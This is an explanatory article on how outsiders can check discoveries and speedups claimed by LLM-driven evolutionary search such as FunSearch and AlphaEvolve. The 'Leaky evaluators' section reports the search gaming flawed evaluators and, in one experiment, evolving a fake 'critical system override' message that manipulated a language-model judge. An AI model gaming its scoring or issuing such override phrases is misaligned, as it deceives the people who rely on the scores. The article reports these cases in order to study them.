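# Independent verification of discoveries and speedups claimed by language-model evolutionary search

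## How the search works and what its claims assert

Evolutionary program search is a way of finding better computer programs, and sometimes better mathematical objects. A language model rewrites a program, and a separate piece of code, the evaluator, runs the new version and gives it a fitness score. The model then rewrites the high-scoring versions, and the process repeats. Google DeepMind introduced the two best-known systems, FunSearch in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025. Other companies have applied the same method to the low-level code that runs on graphics processors.

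The developers report records on mathematical problems, better rules for packing and scheduling, and code that runs faster than experts' versions. Other mathematicians and programmers have checked many of these results, and some held up far better than others. How much a check can establish depends on what the search produced and what the developers claimed about it.

### The loop

A user supplies a first program, which can be very poor, and an evaluator. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch with the cap set problem as their main example. A cap set is a set of n-digit strings, each digit 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different strings add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The problem is to find how large such a set can be. The researchers wrote a fixed skeleton that starts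 from an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority string that does not break the rule. They left only the function that assigns priorities open to change, and began with a version that treats all strings alike. The evaluator runs the skeleton and returns the size of the set.

In each round FunSearch picks two earlier versions of the priority function, favouring high scores and short code. It puts them into a prompt, the weaker one first, and adds the opening line of an empty third function. The language model fills in the third function and the evaluator runs it. If the code crashes, runs out of time or yields an invalid set, FunSearch discards it. Otherwise FunSearch archives the code with its score and can use it in later prompts. The search can work even if most of the model's attempts fail, as long as the evaluator judges them correctly.

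A search that only rewrites its current best program tends to stop improving, so the archive keeps a variety of programs. FunSearch divides the archive into islands. Every four hours it wipes the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from the top program of a surviving island. Within an island, it groups programs by their scores and picks a group with score s with probability proportional to exp(s/T). A lower temperature T favours high-scoring groups more strongly. T falls as programs accumulate, then jumps back up.

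*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) runs the same cycle on longer code. Its model returns search-and-replace edits, so it can change a few lines in a large file. In *AVO*, NVIDIA researchers (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed steps with a coding agent. The agent chooses which earlier versions to read, and it edits, tests and debugs the code. It saves only versions that pass the correctness checks and at least match the best score so far.

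All of these variants depend on the evaluator. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the service strictly maximizes whatever numbers the user submits. InfoQ (2026) pointed out that the search will therefore exploit anything the evaluator fails to measure, for instance by producing fast code with subtle errors that the tests miss. An evaluator is leaky if it gives high scores to candidates that do not meet the intended requirement. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes several leaky evaluators encountered while applying AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. Some leaks arose because the evaluator tested a requirement such as "this function must be positive everywhere" at only a finite number of points, so a function could pass and still be negative between them.

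### Programs that build and programs that search

Anyone can build FunSearch's cap set by running the code of its priority function. An explicit object like this is called a construction. Its existence proves a bound, which is a limit on a quantity whose exact value may be unknown. For example, a cap set of 512 strings of eight digits proves that the maximum for eight digits is at least 512. The code that builds such an object can be very short. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found a few lines of code that generate a related object with 237,984 vectors. People can also read such code. The researchers noticed a symmetry in one evolved function, restricted the next search to symmetric objects, and got a better bound.

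For mathematics, AlphaEvolve usually evolves programs that instead search for a construction themselves, an approach Georgiev and colleagues call "search mode". The evaluator gives each program the best construction so far and a fixed amount of time, say 100 seconds, then scores it by the best construction it finds. A call to the language model is slow and compute-intensive, but one call can produce a program that tries millions of candidates with little computation for each. The final construction often comes from a series of these programs, with early ones making large gains and later ones making small refinements.

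In search mode, a checker can verify the object without looking at the code that found it. But the code gives little insight into why the object is good, and running the last program in the chain will not necessarily recreate the object, because that program started from the results of earlier programs.

The search also has a "generalizer mode", in which the program must produce a construction for every size n and the evaluator scores it on a range of sizes. A good score suggests a pattern, but someone still has to prove that the pattern holds for every n. Packing rules and faster code raise a similar difficulty, since the program itself is the product and will have to work on untested inputs.

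### GPU kernels and the systems that evolve them

A graphics processor, or GPU, is a chip that performs the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. A neural network runs on a GPU as a long series of standard operations, such as multiplying two matrices. Each operation runs as a kernel, a small program that thousands of threads execute in parallel, each on its own share of the data. Most researchers never write kernels, because libraries such as PyTorch pick ready-made ones for them. Those who do often use CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform for its own chips. A kernel's speed depends heavily on how it moves data, because fetching numbers from memory can take longer than multiplying them. A programmer can cut a large matrix product into tiles that fit into fast memory close to the arithmetic units, or merge two operations so that the intermediate result doesn't have to be written to main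 memory. As a result, many kernels can compute the same thing at very different speeds.

A kernel evaluator compiles the candidate, runs it on test inputs and compares the outputs with those of a trusted program, the reference implementation. The outputs rarely match exactly, because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding, so the test accepts differences up to a set tolerance. Then the evaluator times the kernel. The speedup is the running time of a baseline, the program chosen for comparison, divided by the running time of the new kernel. A value below 1 means the new kernel is slower.

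*KernelFoundry* (Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system from Intel, gives the exact scoring rule. A kernel that does not compile scores 0, and one that compiles but gives wrong results scores 0.1. A correct kernel scores 0.5 plus half the ratio of its speedup to a target speedup, with the ratio capped at 1. With the default target of 2, a correct kernel that is as fast as the baseline scores 0.75, and one that is at least twice as fast scores 1.

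In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana AI (2025) generate eight rewrites of a kernel per round. Language models review the rewrites and pick the four they judge most likely to be correct. Only those four go to the GPU, because compiling a kernel takes at least a minute. The company had earlier released the AI CUDA Engineer and withdrew some of the speedups claimed for it.

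### What outsiders can get hold of

The systems differ in ways that decide which checks are possible.

| System | Code under search | Scale of the search | Available to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch (Romera-Paredes and colleagues) | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | About a million model samples | Evolved programs and the core algorithm, without the model or the distributed system |
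| AlphaEvolve (Novikov and colleagues) | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines | Thousands of samples | A notebook of the mathematical results; the system itself as a paid service since July 2026 |
| KernelFoundry (Wiedemann and colleagues) | One kernel | Tens of rounds, about $5.70 per kernel | Code |
| Sakana AI's 2025 system (Lange and colleagues) | One kernel | Eight rewrites per round | Benchmark code and a set of evolved kernels |
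| AVO (Chen and colleagues) | One attention kernel | Seven days, over 500 directions tried, 40 saved versions | A description; the agent is internal to NVIDIA |

The evaluator matters most to anyone checking a result, because it defines what the score means. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced that AlphaEvolve was on general sale. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google provides the language models, the program database and the component that assembles prompts, while each customer writes the evaluator. A company that reports a gain from the service can therefore withhold the one piece of code an outsider would need to interpret that gain.

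In kernel research, Wiedemann and colleagues found that most papers publish average speedups without releasing the kernels, so outsiders have nothing to time. Sakana AI did release the AI CUDA Engineer's kernels. But *EvoEngineer* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which compares such systems, lists it as lacking public code and a public evaluation framework.

### Five assertions in one announcement

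Google DeepMind (2023) announced that FunSearch "made the first discoveries in open problems in mathematical sciences using LLMs", LLMs being large language models. That one clause asserts that the results are correct, that nobody had them before and that the system deserves the credit. Announcements about faster code usually add a figure for the gain and imply that it will carry over to ordinary use. Taken apart, there are five assertions:

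1. The output is valid: it meets the stated requirement.
2. It is new.
3. The gain is as large as stated.
4. The result holds beyond the cases on which the evaluator tested it.
5. The evolutionary search deserves the credit, rather than the language model alone, the people who set up the problem or the sheer amount of computing.

An invented example shows how easily a program can earn a high fitness score that doesn't support a broader claim. Suppose a team wants a faster program for sorting lists of whole numbers. Its evaluator runs each candidate on ten lists of 1,000 numbers, compares the outputs with those of a trusted sort, and returns the speedup over the team's first program, a beginner's method that takes 60 milliseconds per list. All the numbers in the ten lists happen to lie between 0 and 99. The search finds a program that takes 0.05 milliseconds per list. It counts the 0s, 1s,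 2s and so on in each list and writes them out in order. All ten outputs are correct, and the fitness score of 1,200 is the highest of the run.

The program is not new, because textbooks have long taught it as counting sort. A user would not see a 1,200-fold gain either, because the programming language's own sort takes 0.06 milliseconds, which makes the speedup over it 1.2. The program has only a hundred counters, so it crashes on a list that contains the number 100. If the same language model writes the same program when simply asked for a fast way to sort small whole numbers, the evolution contributed nothing. Even validity could fail if the evaluator checked only that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it, because a program that ignored its input and printed a thousand zeros would then score higher still.

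Published work contains versions of all these problems and some safeguards against them. Novikov and colleagues report a 32% speedup of a kernel for attention, the central operation of most language models. To check validity, the evaluator compared each edit with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for every possible input. Few kernel projects take that second step.

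Researchers at Old Dominion University used AlphaEvolve to model how death rates change with age. After about 500 evaluations, the search arrived at the Kannisto model, which was published in the 1990s. In a statement quoted by Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, the researchers call this a rediscovery made without prior knowledge of that literature. The lack of prior knowledge is hard to establish, since the language model's training text may well have contained the formula.

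The size of a gain can depend as much on the baseline as on the code. The attention kernel that Chen and colleagues evolved beat NVIDIA's cuDNN library by up to 3.5% and the open-source FlashAttention-4 by up to 10.5%. The kernel and chip were the same in both comparisons, so the choice of baseline alone tripled the headline figure. Both figures are also the best results from several settings, and for some shorter inputs the difference was within measurement noise.

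Researchers can check whether a gain carries over to new inputs by testing on a held-out set that the search could not optimize for. Novikov and colleagues did this for an evolved rule that chooses tile sizes in a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models. They collected input sizes from actual users, gave the search half of them and tested the rule on the rest. They report an average speedup of 23% over the experts' rule. KernelBench, the standard set of tasks for kernel research, offers much weaker evidence because, as Lange and colleagues note, it tests each kernel on a single input configuration.

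Claims about what deserves credit for a result are the hardest of the five to settle. Novikov and colleagues compared AlphaEvolve with a version that gave the model the same first program every time, so that no improvement could build on another. The full system did clearly better on both problems they tried. This is decent evidence that the archive helps AlphaEvolve, but it doesn't show whether a simpler search would have done as well. The people using the system also contribute to its results. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, a type of point set in a finite plane of q² points. Without hints, it found sets smaller than the whole plane by only on the order of q log q points. After they told it that a saving of about q^(3/2) points was possible, as mathematicians already knew, it soon came close to that saving and eventually matched it. They also report that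 AlphaEvolve always performed much better for users who were experts on the problem.

### Rechecks and re-runs

Outsiders can test a published result in two ways. They can recheck the output, such as a construction or a kernel, without repeating the search that found it. They can also re-run the search, with the same system or another, to see whether it produces something comparable.

FunSearch's cap set of 512 strings is much easier to check than to find again. To check it, a program goes through all 130,816 pairs of strings. For each pair, exactly one third string would complete a forbidden triple, and the program tests whether that string is in the set. An ordinary computer does this in moments, and the result is conclusive. Only four of the 140 runs by Romera-Paredes and colleagues found a set of that size. At that rate, a single re-run has about a 97% chance of failing, and an outsider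 would need roughly a hundred runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. A failed re-run is almost no evidence about whether the cap set is valid, but it is relevant to how reliable the search is, and so to how much credit the search deserves.

Rechecks of kernels are less conclusive, since running times depend on the machine. Wiedemann and colleagues timed 40 of the AI CUDA Engineer's published kernels on an older NVIDIA chip than the one Sakana AI had used. The average speedup on 20 single operations fell from 1.42 to 1.01, which is almost no gain, while on 20 combined operations it barely changed, from 1.59 to 1.61. They caution that figures from the two chips are not directly comparable, because the PyTorch baseline also runs at a different speed on each. The drop therefore does not prove the original timings wrong.

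Exact re-runs are often impossible because companies retire their models. The AI CUDA Engineer had used six language models, but when Wiedemann and colleagues wanted to compare their own search with it on equal terms, they could still get only one of them. AlphaEvolve's 2025 results came from two Gemini 2.0 models, neither of which was among those that Google Cloud offered for the service in late 2026. The service's default model changed three times between June and October of that year, although users can choose a specific model from those still on offer. Georgiev and colleagues expect others to be able to reproduce their results in full, given the published information and "enough experiments", but anyone who tries on the public service today will be using a different model.

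## Checking mathematical constructions by exact arithmetic and proof

Checking whether a construction is valid requires only the object and the definition it has to satisfy, so it is still possible after the model that produced the construction has been retired. For example, a set of strings with no forbidden triple is a cap set, regardless of how it was found.

In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) say a problem has a generator-verifier gap when its solution is hard to find but a short program can check it. They collected 113 such problems, most of them unsolved, and published the checking code with them. A person can check a solution without understanding it. For example, one of the AlphaEvolve results that Georgiev and colleagues published is a function with 50,000 steps. It is so irregular that it is difficult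 to plot, but a computer can calculate its score exactly.

### Strings, spheres and matrix products

Checking FunSearch's 512 strings pair by pair involves no rounding, because the strings contain only the digits 0, 1 and 2. Each pair has a forbidden third string, which repeats the pair's digit where the two strings match and has the remaining digit where they differ. For example, the forbidden string for 00112201 and 01122200 is 02102202. FunSearch's set contains none of these forbidden strings, so it is valid, but the check does not rule out a valid set of 513.

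Sphere arrangements are harder to check because their coordinates are not naturally whole numbers. The kissing number problem asks how many unit spheres can touch a central unit sphere without overlapping. Novikov and colleagues report an arrangement of 593 in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Each outer sphere's centre must be exactly 2 from the central sphere's centre and at least 2 from every other outer sphere's centre. Computers normally store coordinates as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so two spheres whose centres are a computed distance of 2 apart may still overlap slightly. AlphaEvolve's evaluator added up the overlaps and tried to bring the total to zero. Georgiev and colleagues explain that the total often stops at a tiny positive number, and someone then has to prove that the approximate arrangement can be turned into an exact one.

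Integer coordinates make that proof short. Multiplying all the coordinates by a very large number and rounding them gives integer vectors whose lengths are no longer exactly equal. The construction still works if the distance between any two of these points is at least the length of the longest vector. In the triangle formed by the origin and any two points, the side joining the two points is then at least as long as either of the other sides. No other angle is therefore larger than the one at the origin, which must be at least 60 degrees because the largest angle of a triangle always is. Rescaling every vector to length 2 preserves these angles, so the rescaled points are at least 2 apart.

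The check compares squared lengths with squared distances for all 175,528 pairs. These squares are whole numbers, so the program needs no square roots or rounding. Rounding the coordinates of a valid arrangement in which spheres touch exactly could make it fail this test, but any set of integer vectors that passes gives a valid arrangement. The 593 vectors pass, which proves that the kissing number in 11 dimensions is at least 593.

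A finite calculation can settle whether a scheme for multiplying matrices works for all of the infinitely many possible inputs. The schoolbook method for two 4×4 matrices uses 64 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen multiplied 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method recursively gives 49 for the 4×4 case. Novikov and colleagues report a scheme from AlphaEvolve that uses 48 and works for complex numbers. Checking the scheme can't show whether anyone had reached 48 before, which requires a search of the literature.

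A scheme for multiplying two matrices, A and B, is a list of products. Each product multiplies a weighted sum of entries of A by a weighted sum of entries of B, and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of these products. Multiplying everything out shows whether each entry is correct. Strassen's method, for instance, gets the top right entry by adding a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂. The a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel, leaving a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is the correct entry by definition.

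For the 4×4 scheme, a program computes the coefficient of each of the 256 pairs of an A entry and a B entry in each of the 16 entries of the answer. Of these 4,096 coefficients, 64 must equal 1 and the rest 0. If they all match, the scheme is correct for every pair of matrices, which a trial on a few random matrices would not prove. The expansion never swaps the order of an A factor and a B factor, so the entries can themselves be matrices. This lets users apply the scheme recursively to larger matrices, as they can with Strassen's. Some other methods with fewer than 49 multiplications do not allow this.

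The comparison requires exact weights. AlphaEvolve's evaluator rounded each weight to the nearest whole or half number before testing the scheme, so an approximately correct scheme could not pass. A checker can avoid fractions by doubling every weight. Each term in a coefficient is a product of three weights, so the required values become 8 and 0.

Each of these checks proves a bound in one direction, and sometimes an existing theorem supplies the other. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. They wanted to fit as many 1s as possible into a grid of 0s and 1s without having three rows and three columns whose nine crossings all contain 1s. To check a grid with 11 rows and 21 columns, a program goes through the 165 sets of three rows and checks that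 at most two columns have a 1 in all three.

They found a valid grid of that size with 116 ones, and other mathematicians had already proved that no valid grid of that size can have more. If the earlier proof is right, the maximum is exactly 116. They also settled two other grid sizes this way, for at most about $30 per size. For 41 further sizes, their valid grid has fewer ones than the proved limit, and rechecking the grid cannot show whether a better one exists or the limit is too high.

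### A bound worked by hand

The first autocorrelation inequality, one of AlphaEvolve's best-known test problems, concerns functions rather than finite sets. Take a function f that is never negative and is zero outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. Its self-convolution is

(f∗f)(t) = ∫ f(x) f(t − x) dx.

If f describes how likely a random number is to fall near each point, then f∗f does the same for the sum of two such numbers. The sum cannot spread out perfectly evenly, and the inequality makes this precise by requiring the peak of f∗f to be at least C times the square of the area under f. The problem is to find the largest C for which this holds for every f.

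For any function, the peak divided by the square of the area is an upper bound on C. A step function avoids the care with integrals that a smoothly varying function would require. It divides the interval into n equal steps of width w = 1/(2n), with heights h₀, h₁, …, hₙ₋₁.

1. Steps i and j together contribute a triangle to f∗f. Its height is w·hᵢ·hⱼ, its centre is at t = −1/2 + (i + j + 1)w, and it falls to zero at a distance w on either side.
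2. A sum of such triangles is made of straight pieces, with corners only at multiples of w from the left end. A function of this kind has its maximum at a corner, so there are finitely many places to look.
3. At the corner where i + j = k, all other triangles are zero. The value there is w·cₖ, where cₖ is the sum of hᵢhⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k.
4. The area under f is w·S, where S is the sum of the heights. Dividing the peak by the squared area gives w·max(cₖ)/(w²S²), which equals 2n·max(cₖ)/S².

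With whole-number heights, the result is a fraction that can be worked out on paper.

| Heights | Values of cₖ | S | Upper bound on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 2 | 4 × 2 / 4 = 2 |
| 2, 1 | 4, 4, 1 | 3 | 4 × 4 / 9 = 16/9 ≈ 1.778 |
| 8, 4, 3 | 64, 64, 64, 24, 9 | 15 | 6 × 64 / 225 ≈ 1.707 |
| 16, 8, 6, 5 | 256, 256, 256, 256, 116, 60, 25 | 35 | 8 × 256 / 1,225 ≈ 1.672 |

Two equal steps make a constant function, whose self-convolution has a sharp peak in the middle. Making the left step twice as high as the right flattens the peak into a plateau, and no other two-step function does better. The longer rows extend the plateau. Continuing the pattern brings the bound down towards π/2 (about 1.571), the bound from the smooth function 1/√(2x + 1/2).

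Mathematicians once conjectured that the answer was π/2, but a numerical search can find a step function with as few as ten steps that gives a smaller value. According to Georgiev and colleagues, the best published bound before AlphaEvolve was 1.50992. AlphaEvolve reached 1.5032 after they gave it a description of an optimization method from the earlier work. Its functions have dense, irregular spikes, unlike the ordered rows above, but the same formula applies. A computer stores each height as a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2, so a checker can treat the published heights as exact fractions and calculate the bound without rounding. The checker must also confirm that f is never negative, which for a step function means checking its n heights.

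Checking a single example cannot establish a lower bound on C, because a lower bound must hold for all functions. The best lower bound was 1.28, and it came from a separate argument that covered all functions at once.

### Leaky evaluators

AlphaEvolve exploited a flaw in the evaluator for the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues gave it, a relative of the autocorrelation inequality. The problem is to determine how much a function can overlap with a shifted copy of itself when the overlap must stay large for every shift between 0 and 1. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. Every time, the search eventually arrived at a highly irregular function for which the estimates were badly wrong, and the score became impossibly high. The researchers write that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions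 with fixed step sizes. The integrals for these functions are finite sums, as in the worked example.

Another scoring flaw came from joining points with straight lines. The minimum density of triangles (sets of three nodes all joined to one another) in a large network depends on its density of edges. Plotting this minimum against edge density gives a known curve, parts of which bulge upwards. AlphaEvolve had to approximate the curve by proposing 100 networks. The evaluator plotted each network as a point on the graph, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and gave better scores for a smaller area under the lines. But a straight line across a bulge runs below the true curve, through combinations of densities that no network has. AlphaEvolve placed the points to cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and its area came out smaller than the true minimum.

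The researchers repaired this evaluator with a simple inequality. When the edge density rises, the lowest possible triangle density cannot fall, and it rises by at most three times as much. The new evaluator therefore drew a horizontal line to the left from each point and a line of slope 3 to the right, and measured the area under all of these lines. The true curve never goes above any of the lines, so no choice of networks can score better than the true curve. With this change, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

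In both cases the researchers could recognise the scores as impossible because they violated known theorems. An open problem may have no such theorem to check against. It is safer to do what the researchers did with the triangles and prove that the evaluator's score is a true bound for every candidate.

A search can also exploit rounding errors. One problem is to find seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius, each touching all the others. Nearly parallel cylinders can meet extremely far away, where numerical errors are large, so the evaluator required every contact to occur inside a cube with sides of length 100. For a problem about where a function last changes sign, the researchers compared a fast floating-point evaluator, which the search could exploit, with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. Another way to avoid rounding is to restrict the candidates. To count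 how often points lie on lines, the researchers allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts, which excludes arrangements that cannot be drawn on such a grid.

When an evaluator relies on a language model, a program can score well by manipulating the model. As an experiment, Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write programs to solve a logic puzzle about three guards, some of whom lie, and three doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. A cheap language model played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that should have won $110 every time, but they earned only $83 on average because the model misunderstood them. After many rewordings, the winning program instead announced a fake "critical system override" that ordered the guard to tell the truth. It earned the full $110 in every trial without solving the puzzle.

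### Nearly exact candidates

The integer test for spheres works because the problem consists of inequalities. If the spheres have a little room to spare, small enough changes in their positions do not violate those inequalities. When a problem requires exact equality, a solution with even a tiny error does not prove that an exact solution exists nearby.

Another example is a spherical design of degree t, a set of points on a sphere over which every polynomial of degree up to t has the same average as over the whole sphere. Georgiev and colleagues accepted a set if its total error was below 10⁻⁸. By that standard, AlphaEvolve improved on the literature for the ordinary sphere, with 198 points at degree 19 and 234 at degree 21. But Georgiev and colleagues point out that these sets are only high-precision candidates, and they left to future work a computer-assisted proof that an exact design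 exists close to each one. These results are therefore less firmly established than the 593-sphere result, even though both appear as improved bounds in the same paper.

With seven cylinders, AlphaEvolve reduced the error to about 10⁻²³, and other mathematicians had already proved that an exact arrangement exists. With eight, the error did not fall below 0.003, which suggests but does not prove that an exact arrangement of eight is impossible.

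Wang and colleagues also separate verified results from conjectures in their scoring. A construction counts as verified if it passes checkers that test every required property. When a problem asks for a formula, they compare the formula's value with a reference number to as many as 20 digits, and they describe a match as a high-confidence conjecture until someone proves it.

Careful programming can sometimes turn an estimate into a proof. In a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, the goal is to find the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns in different planes. Georgiev and colleagues divided space into small cells, moved the object in very small steps and counted only the cells that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This proved that AlphaEvolve's sofa has a volume of at least 1.81, while their best estimate was 1.84. For the two earlier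 designs they had only estimates, 1.7391 and 1.7699. Given this margin, the new sofa is very likely larger, but a proof would also need rigorous upper bounds on the volumes of the other two.

### From a pattern to a proof

An exact check at several sizes does not prove that a pattern continues. In one problem, the goal is to choose a set of N numbers modulo a prime p, with N close to the square root of p, so that pairs of members give few distinct sums and few distinct products. A standard construction gives about N^1.5 of each. For primes near one billion, AlphaEvolve produced valid sets that did slightly better. Georgiev and colleagues analysed the method behind these sets and concluded that the advantage came from the relatively small sizes and would become negligible as p grew.

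The AlphaEvolve work on Kakeya sets shows what it takes to establish a pattern for every size. Over a field with p elements, for a prime p, all arithmetic is modulo p and three-dimensional space has only p³ points. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the problem is to make it as small as possible. AlphaEvolve worked in generalizer mode, with a score averaged over many large values of p.

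Whenever a program did well on a large range of primes, the researchers gave it to Deep Think, a Google DeepMind reasoning system, and asked for a formula for the size of the set. They compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. A match gave them some confidence that the proof that came with the formula was correct. For one construction, they also used AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, to turn the written proof into a formal one in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every logical step.

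One of the three-dimensional constructions has p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points and works for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. A program can confirm this case by finding a line in each of the 31 directions, and can then do the same for 13, 17 and so on. But there are infinitely many such primes, so the general claim needs a proof.

The procedure failed in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves, a more advanced part of number theory, and was too difficult for AlphaProof, which could complete the simpler proof only because Lean's mathematical library already contained everything it needed. There is also no exact formula for the size of the four-dimensional sets, only an approximation with an error term that grows like p^1.5, so the researchers could not compare predicted and actual sizes. They checked the proofs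 for four and five dimensions by hand. Like most results in mathematics, these therefore rest on proofs that a few experts have read.

Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants make a certain inequality about polynomials true. They asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would rule out all the other pairs, but some of those pairs survived. The researchers then realised that they had overlooked one of their own conditions, that the roots of the polynomial must add up to zero. Because finding polynomials that rule out some pairs cannot prove that the surviving pairs work, they published two sharper inequalities as conjectures. Tang proved both with a new method after the paper's first release.

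### What a formal proof certifies

When Lean accepts a proof, the statement as written in Lean follows from the axioms, so readers don't have to trust Deep Think or AlphaProof, or rely on a referee to catch a missing case. The main remaining risk is that the statement differs from the intended one, because Lean cannot check whether a definition matches what its author meant.

Suppose someone defined Kakeya sets in Lean but mistakenly required lines only in directions whose first coordinate is not zero. For p = 5, 45 of the 53 points in the construction above contain a line in each of those directions. Lean would accept a correct proof that 45 points are enough, and a reader who looked only at the result would think the bound had improved. So a person still has to read the definitions and the final statement, although not the proof.

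A formal proof of an upper bound leaves open whether a smaller set exists. It also does not show that the result is new, since Lean accepts constructions copied from a textbook. Checking novelty requires a comparison with the literature. Georgiev and colleagues compared their four-dimensional Kakeya set with one that Bukh and Chao published in 2021. After a trivial change of variables, the two sets agreed exactly outside a three-dimensional subspace and were fairly similar inside it. The researchers had not explicitly given AlphaEvolve the 2021 paper.

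## Whether the mathematical results were new and important

A correct construction may still be old or unimportant. AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications raises both doubts. An exact check of its coefficients shows that it works. But mathematicians have counted multiplications for 4×4 matrices under several different rules since the 1960s, and under some of those rules they long ago found methods that use fewer than 49.

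### Strassen's seven products

Strassen's 1969 method multiplies two 2×2 matrices by computing seven products. For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

| Product | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) | 1 × (−2) = −2 |
| p₂ | (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| p₃ | (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| p₄ | (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | (−2) × 15 = −30 |
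| p₅ | (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| p₆ | a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| p₇ | (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | 2 × 11 = 22 |

The top row of the answer is p₅ + p₄ − p₂ + p₆ = 19 and p₁ + p₂ = 22. The bottom row is p₃ + p₆ = 43 and p₅ + p₇ + p₁ − p₃ = 50. The schoolbook method gives the same four numbers with eight multiplications.

Saving that one multiplication takes 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4. That isn't worthwhile for single numbers, but it reduces the total work when the entries are themselves large matrices, because multiplying large matrices takes far more work than adding them.

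Two 4×4 matrices can be multiplied this way by cutting each into four 2×2 blocks and applying the formulas to the blocks. That takes seven products of 2×2 matrices, each requiring seven multiplications of numbers, for a total of 49. The same method works for 8×8 matrices, 16×16 matrices and so on. Every doubling of the size multiplies the count by 7, so the number of multiplications for n×n matrices grows like n^2.807, where 2.807 is the base-2 logarithm of 7.

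Multiplying 4×4 block matrices with 48 products instead of 49 lowers the exponent to 2.792, because the number of multiplications grows by a factor of 48 each time the matrix size quadruples. Matrices with 4,096 rows need six levels of recursion, so the total is 48⁶ multiplications, about 12% fewer than 49⁶.

### Earlier methods with fewer than 49

In 1968, a year before Strassen's paper, Shmuel Winograd published a trick that multiplies 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers with 48 multiplications. It rests on the identity

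a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₂b₁.

The right-hand side has three multiplications where the left has two. But a₁a₂ depends only on a row of A and b₂b₁ only on a column of B, so a program can compute each of these products once and reuse it. For 4×4 matrices, the rows need 8 such products, the columns need 8, and the 16 entries of the answer need two more each, which makes 48 in total. Abraham Waksman reduced the count to 46 in 1970 with a method that divides by 2, and Andreas Rosowski later reached 46 without the division.

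All three methods require entries that commute, meaning that xy always equals yx. For example, the right-hand side of Winograd's identity expands to include the term b₂a₂, while the left-hand side has a₂b₂. These are equal for numbers but usually not for matrices. The methods therefore fail when the entries are matrix blocks, so they can't be used recursively to get a lower exponent.

AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system built for matrix multiplication, found a method with 47 multiplications that does work on blocks. It is valid only in characteristic 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, as in arithmetic on single bits. There, an unwanted term cancels if it appears an even number of times, so the test only checks whether each of the 4,096 coefficients is odd or even as required. In ordinary arithmetic, the leftover terms would make the answer wrong.

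One earlier result is comparable to AlphaEvolve's. In November 2024, six months before Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, Igor Kaporin published complex-valued solutions of the coefficient equations, found by nonlinear least squares, a standard numerical method. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic cite him in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (2026). In a footnote to its companion paper, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2026), they mention that a similar result had been announced earlier.

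Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, an entry in the research group's list of open problems, nevertheless credits AlphaEvolve with the first such scheme over the complex numbers. Judging by the dates, Kaporin's scheme seems to have come first. According to Dumas and colleagues, however, other researchers have shown that the two schemes differ, since Kaporin's requires complex numbers and AlphaEvolve's does not.

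| Method | Multiplications | Where it works | Usable on blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | Entries that commute | No |
| Strassen applied twice, 1969 | 49 | Everywhere | Yes |
| Waksman, 1970 | 46 | Entries that commute, if halving is possible | No |
| Rosowski | 46 | Entries that commute | No |
| AlphaTensor | 47 | Characteristic 2 | Yes |
| Kaporin, 2024 | 48 | Complex numbers | Yes |
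| AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | 48 | Complex numbers | Yes |
| Dumas and colleagues, first version June 2025 | 48 | Wherever halving is possible | Yes |

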